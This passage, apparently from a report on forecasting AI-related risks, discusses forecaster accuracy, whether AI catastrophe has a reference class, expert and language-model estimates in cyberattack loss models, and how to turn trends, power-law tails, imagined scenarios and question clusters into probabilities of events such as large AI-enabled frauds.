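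Overall, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat extrapolation. It's therefore worth comparing a panel's forecast of fraud losses with a simple trend line before relying on it.

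Short-term accuracy also did little to help choose between long-term forecasts. The participants who were most accurate in the short term were not consistently more or less worried about existential risks than the rest. Giving their forecasts extra weight, much as in Cooke's method, would probably have changed the group's long-term estimates very little.

### Is there a reference class for an AI catastrophe?

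Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore probability estimates of existential risk from AI. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no such reference class, because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and past accidents provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

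A forecaster without past cases could use a theory instead. Astronomers, for example, use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor say that no comparable theory exists for AI, which leaves only personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

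They also show that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether their very small probabilities are too high. If someone gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, and it doesn't happen, their Brier score is 0.01² = 0.0001, a penalty too small to notice beside the effects of luck on ordinary questions. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never forecasts below 1%. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which one was better.

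Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, but they think extinction by AI is much too far from anything in the record. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respects, and forecasters still manage. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but forecasters could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between that case and extinction by AI is one of degree.

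In that case, their objection applies much less to most of the forecasts in wave 9. Forecasters have a long record of cybercrime losses to work from. An event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage is harder to forecast, but they can start from past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, even if AI's role is new. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects worthwhile. Their objection is strongest against the panel's estimates for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

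A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that it is low, or in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. They answer that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it doesn't make a low estimate more reliable than a high one.

Even unreliable estimates can be useful if organisers repeat them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues for tracking forecasts over time to see how beliefs about risks are changing. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on its panel raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. This doesn't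 show that harm is growing, but if the estimates keep rising, the earlier ones were probably too low.

### Experts inside cyber risk models

Experts may find it easier to judge one step of an attack than the total harm from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. Each model calculates

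expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The researchers first estimated these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from a standard hacking test, but nothing harder. When a new AI model comes out, the researchers can enter its test score into the calculation without consulting the experts again.

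Collecting expert forecasts takes a lot of work. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert makes up to 50 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. Even so, one expert's estimate for an AI-assisted attack was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With nine people, one such mistake can noticeably change the result.

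To cover the other eight types of attack, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of experts. They gave it five invented professional profiles and asked each for estimates and reasons. On the ransomware model, where they could compare it with human experts, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, an estimator that is 70% lower on two factors and agrees on the rest will produce a total about 11 times smaller (1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11).

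The five profiles' forecasts also varied less than the human experts' did. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five profiles came from the same model and probably shared its mistakes. Sometimes the model even predicted less harm from a more capable AI.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected losses. In the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce them. The original estimates included a small chance of enormous losses, which raised the average. Part of the reduction arose because the language model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range, which lowered the average even where it predicted that AI would make little difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

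Newer language models may do better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Dominus replies in *The copier line* (2026) that on questions taken from prediction markets, no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price it was given. If so, a model could do well on those questions by staying close to the price. It could not do that when forecasting how many more attacks a ransomware gang would launch with a better AI, because nobody publishes a market price for that.

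The method also has a limited range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), does not claim that it works for diffuse harms that spread over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Emotional dependence and loss of skill would be similarly difficult to model, because there is no attack to break into steps. For cyberattacks, the paper suggests checking the model against real losses. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, the model needs revising. But this check requires good loss records, which do not exist for ransomware.

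## How can a trend be turned into the probability of an event?

To estimate the chance of a billion-dollar fraud from annual fraud losses, a forecaster has to assume a *hazard rate* (the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened yet) and decide how that rate changes as losses grow. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the assumed rate.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

Suppose that qualifying events arrive independently of one another at a rate *r*(*t*), which can change over time. In a very short interval Δ*t*, the chance of an event is about *r*(*t*) × Δ*t*, so the chance of no event is 1 − *r*(*t*) × Δ*t*. Multiplying these chances for every interval up to a date *T* gives the chance that nothing happens at all. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−∫*r*(*t*) d*t*), and the chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

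P(at least one event by *T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral is the number of events to expect by *T*. At a constant 0.02 a year, ten years gives 0.2 expected events and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%. If the rate grows by a fraction *g* each year from a starting value *r*₀, the integral is

*r*₀ × ((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

For an invented event with a starting rate of 0.02, this gives:

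| Yearly growth in the rate | Chance within 3 years | Expected events in 10 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.20 | 18% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.33 | 28% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.97 | 62% |

The growth assumption hardly affects the probability over three years, but it matters most over ten. Even doubling the starting rate to 0.04, with no growth, gives a ten-year probability of only 33%.

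The growth rate is also hard to estimate. If the hazard rate for a giant fraud started at 0.02 a year and grew at the same rate as reported cybercrime losses, the ten-year probability would be 56% at the recent growth rate of 27% a year, but 34% at the 14% that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects if AI progress is slow. The hazard rate might not track losses, since ordinary scams can raise the total without making a giant fraud more likely.

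### Working backwards from a forecast

The same formula can reveal the yearly risk implied by a forecast. If the probability is P₁ by one date and P₂ by a later one, the average rate between them is

ln((1 − P₁) ÷ (1 − P₂)) ÷ years between the dates.

Multiplying the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey gave a chance of about 15.5% that a major AI-driven harm event happens by 2031. Doing the same for 2035, and taking each date as the end of the year, gives these implied rates:

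| Period | Probability by the end | Implied risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.1% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 5.1% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 4.0% |

The risk doesn't rise steadily. If it started at 3% and grew by 14% a year, the event would be more than 99% likely by 2050. Given these figures, the experts may still expect AI to become more dangerous.

One reason is that forecasters disagree. Suppose two forecasters both expect the hazard rate to grow by 5% a year, but one starts from 1% and the other from 8%. Averaging their probabilities for the same three dates and working backwards gives implied rates of 4.7%, 4.9% and 4.5%, which are almost flat even though both forecasters expect a rising trend. This happens because an implied rate covers only the cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. The pessimist gives a 38% chance of reaching the end of 2035 without the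 event and the optimist gives 89%, so the optimist's lower rate counts for more as time passes, which offsets the growth that both expect. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts, so this effect could be substantial.

Another problem is that multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 30%, 62% and 90%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at 40%, 10% and 25%. The medians, 62% and 25%, multiply to 15.5%. But the experts' probabilities for 2031 are 12%, 6.2% and 22.5%, with a median of 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this by calculating each expert's yearly risk before taking the median.

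Implied rates can also reveal odd patterns in a forecast. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This implies a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year from then until 2100. The experts may think that a civilisation that survives the first decades of powerful AI will have learned to control it. Or people may find it hard to adjust their answers enough when a question covers fifty years instead of twenty.

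Organisers can instead ask for a yearly rate. In a separate study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. If these rates stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 3% and 14% respectively.

### Do small harms predict large ones?

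So far the hazard rate has been a guess. If smaller events of the same kind are common, a forecaster can estimate it from them:

rate of large events = rate of all events × share of events that are large.

The second factor is hard to estimate because large events are rare. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) addresses this problem for attacks as deadly as those in New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people. It used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, in which the deadliest attack other than 11 September killed about 500 people.

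Attack sizes have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would allow. Above about ten deaths, the data fit a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in size makes attacks rarer by the same factor, here about 25. There were 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number on the scale of 11 September was

994 × (2,749 ÷ 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.38,

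which gives a 32% chance of at least one in forty years.

Clauset and Woodard removed the 11 September attack before fitting the curve, so it couldn't influence the estimate of its own probability. They also refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data and tried other shapes. A log-normal curve, whose tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's, gave a probability of 11%. A stretched exponential gave 19%, and two versions of the power law gave 30% and 35%. The data couldn't show which shape was right. The 90% interval for the 35% estimate ran from 18% to 67%. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%.

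The paper makes a good case that the attack was not a freak event. It is less useful to someone who needs a precise probability, and its forecasts for 2012 to 2021 were even wider because they depended on the future number of attacks. Here too, the assumed trend affected the result more than the choice of curve did. At 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack on that scale was 4% to 12%. At 2,000 a year, roughly the 2007 level, it was 19% to 46%, and at 10,000 it was 64% to 94%.

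For fraud, the shape of the tail could matter even more. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals commit 1,000 frauds of at least $1 million each year. If frauds ten times larger are ten times rarer, we should expect an average of one fraud of at least $1 billion a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%. If they are 25 times rarer, as with terrorist attacks, the chance falls to 6%. If they are 100 times rarer, it is 0.1%. The FBI's annual totals are compatible with any of these three rates because they don't list individual losses by size.

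### When small events mislead

The calculation works only if one distribution covers both small and large events and keeps its shape over time. There is some evidence of this for terrorism. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. In a *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on the paper, Clauset and Woodard call this global regularity a puzzle, given how much each attack depends on local circumstances. Because the pattern is unexplained, it could end for reasons nobody understands.

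Extrapolation can fail most obviously when a new mechanism causes the harm. Based on past attacks, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 11 September at only 2.3% over the forty years they studied. If AI made such weapons much easier to build, old attacks would be a poor guide to new ones. An AI agent that breaks into a bank's payment system also uses a different mechanism from a romance scam, so data on a million romance scams would be little help in estimating how often it will succeed.

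Attackers and defenders also adapt, more at some sizes of loss than at others. Banks examine a $100 million transfer far more carefully than a $1,000 one, which might make very large frauds rarer than the curve predicts. But a gang that has found a way past those checks will aim for the largest sum it can move. Clauset and Woodard didn't model prevention, so they in effect assume that it will work about as well as it did in the past.

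A third problem is that failures can be correlated. Suppose that each of twenty banks has a 1% chance of a major theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 18%, and the chance of two or more is under 2%. If all twenty use the same voice-recognition software and its failure is the only danger, the chance of at least one theft is 1%, but criminals can rob all twenty at once. Separate records of small thefts at each bank might never reveal the shared weakness. Events can also trigger one another. Mohler's (2014) *Discussion* of Clauset and Woodard's paper refers to "self-exciting" models, in which one attack temporarily raises the chance of the next. Fraud probably works like this when criminals copy a successful trick.

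### Events that have never happened

If the data contain no smaller events of the same kind, forecasters have to estimate an event's rate another way. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for AI catastrophes that combines storytelling with insurance methods. It divides events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past data consider only the first group, and so tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst case on record. The paper calls this the *Lucretius problem*, a term it takes from the writer Nassim Taleb.

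In their procedure, one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who did what and where someone could have stopped it. Separate underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, then estimate its yearly rate and the losses it would cause. An agency adds the result to the total for known risks, publishes it and commissions another story:

expected yearly loss = sum of (rate × average loss) over observed and imagined events.

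A story with a rate of 0.5% a year and losses of $100 billion would therefore add $500 million a year to expected losses. Keeping the two teams separate matters because people who have just written a vivid story are poor judges of how likely it is. The underwriters can give even a terrifying story a rate close to zero.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and gave them the wind speed and direction. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They didn't have to estimate the probability of the attack, so the exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of the method.

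A story's probability is hard to estimate partly because of the conjunction rule, under which each added detail makes the story less likely. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. Underwriters have to decide which wider class of events the story represents, such as any radioactive bomb in any American city, and make sure that two stories don't count the same disaster twice. Carpenter and colleagues calculate that analysts who skip this work will underestimate risk. However, their calculation assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, and nobody can check that for events that have never happened. The procedure seems better suited to finding neglected dangers and ways to prevent them than to measuring their probability.

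*Conditional trees* attach an unprecedented event to earlier ones that people will be able to observe. For an indicator C and a distant outcome U,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U if C doesn't happen).

This forces a forecaster's probabilities to be consistent. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 10% likely, and would raise that to 16% if an indicator appeared and lower it to 4% if it didn't. They must then think the indicator is 50% likely to appear. If they think it is only 10% likely to appear, at least one of the other numbers has to change.

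McCaslin and colleagues used such answers to measure how informative each question was about whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The measure combines how much an answer would change the forecast with how likely that answer is, so a question about a dramatic event that will almost certainly never occur scores badly. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the most informative was whether AI systems would do something on the scale of freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year.

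Even so, the best question in the study scored only about 6% of the maximum possible. Only eight superforecasters supplied the ratings, and they were predicting how their own beliefs would change. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether people update as they said they would.

### A cluster of questions about fraud

Scenarios describe broad futures but are too vague to score, and a single precise forecast may be about something that hardly matters. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, suggest connecting the two with clusters of short-term questions whose answers would differ between scenarios. They use four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding", as an example. Signs of a triumphant China might include economic growth above 10% in 2023, control of a disputed island, and a Chinese television network overtaking Voice of America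 among African audiences. No single sign would be conclusive, but if the forecast probabilities of all of them rose, planners would have reason to reconsider before any of the events had happened.

The questions should be diverse, so that one misleading sign doesn't decide the result, and *diagnostic*, meaning that their answers would differ between scenarios. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a simplified version that measures how far the crowd's forecasts for each indicator depart from that indicator's past trend. This makes it easy to see that something has changed, but not why.

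A small cluster for AI-enabled fraud could distinguish three scenarios. In the first, AI gets past existing defences and drives losses up. In the second, losses rise mainly for other reasons, such as cryptocurrency and forced labour in scam centres. In the third, defences hold and losses level off. The percentages below are invented, and show how likely a "yes" would be in each scenario:

| Question | AI beats defences | Other causes | Defences hold |
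|---|---|---|---|
| Will losses reported to the FBI exceed $30 billion for 2027? | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Will business email compromise losses exceed $4 billion for 2027? | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Will investigators confirm a theft of at least $100 million using a cloned voice or face by the end of 2027? | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Will the FBI's AI-related losses for 2027 be at least triple those for 2025? | 70% | 40% | 30% |

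The first question gets the most news coverage but barely separates the first two scenarios. The fourth is weak because the FBI's label counts mentions of AI, which may rise as people hear more about it. The question about business email compromise is more useful for telling the scenarios apart. Losses from this fraud have barely grown, possibly because companies confirm payments through a second channel, so a jump to $4 billion would suggest that criminals were using AI to get around such checks.

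Suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely, and the answers are "yes" to the first and fourth questions and "no" to the other two. Multiplying the probabilities in each column and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 41% for AI beating defences, 51% for other causes and 8% for defences holding. So total losses could pass $30 billion and AI-related losses could triple without AI being the most likely explanation. If the answer to the email question were also "yes", the probability of AI beating defences would rise to 82%. Multiplying assumes that the answers are independent within each scenario. If victims became more willing to report, several answers could change together, and 82% would be too high.

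These weights can then go into the formula for the probability of an event. Suppose the hazard rate for a billion-dollar theft from a bank is 4% a year if AI beats defences, 1% if other causes drive the losses, and 0.5% if defences hold. The weighted average of the five-year probabilities is then 10% with the first set of answers and 16% with the second. The cluster is a reason to move from one figure to the other, but it can't be used to test the three hazard rates. Testing them would require banks or investigators to publish the sizes of the largest individual thefts.
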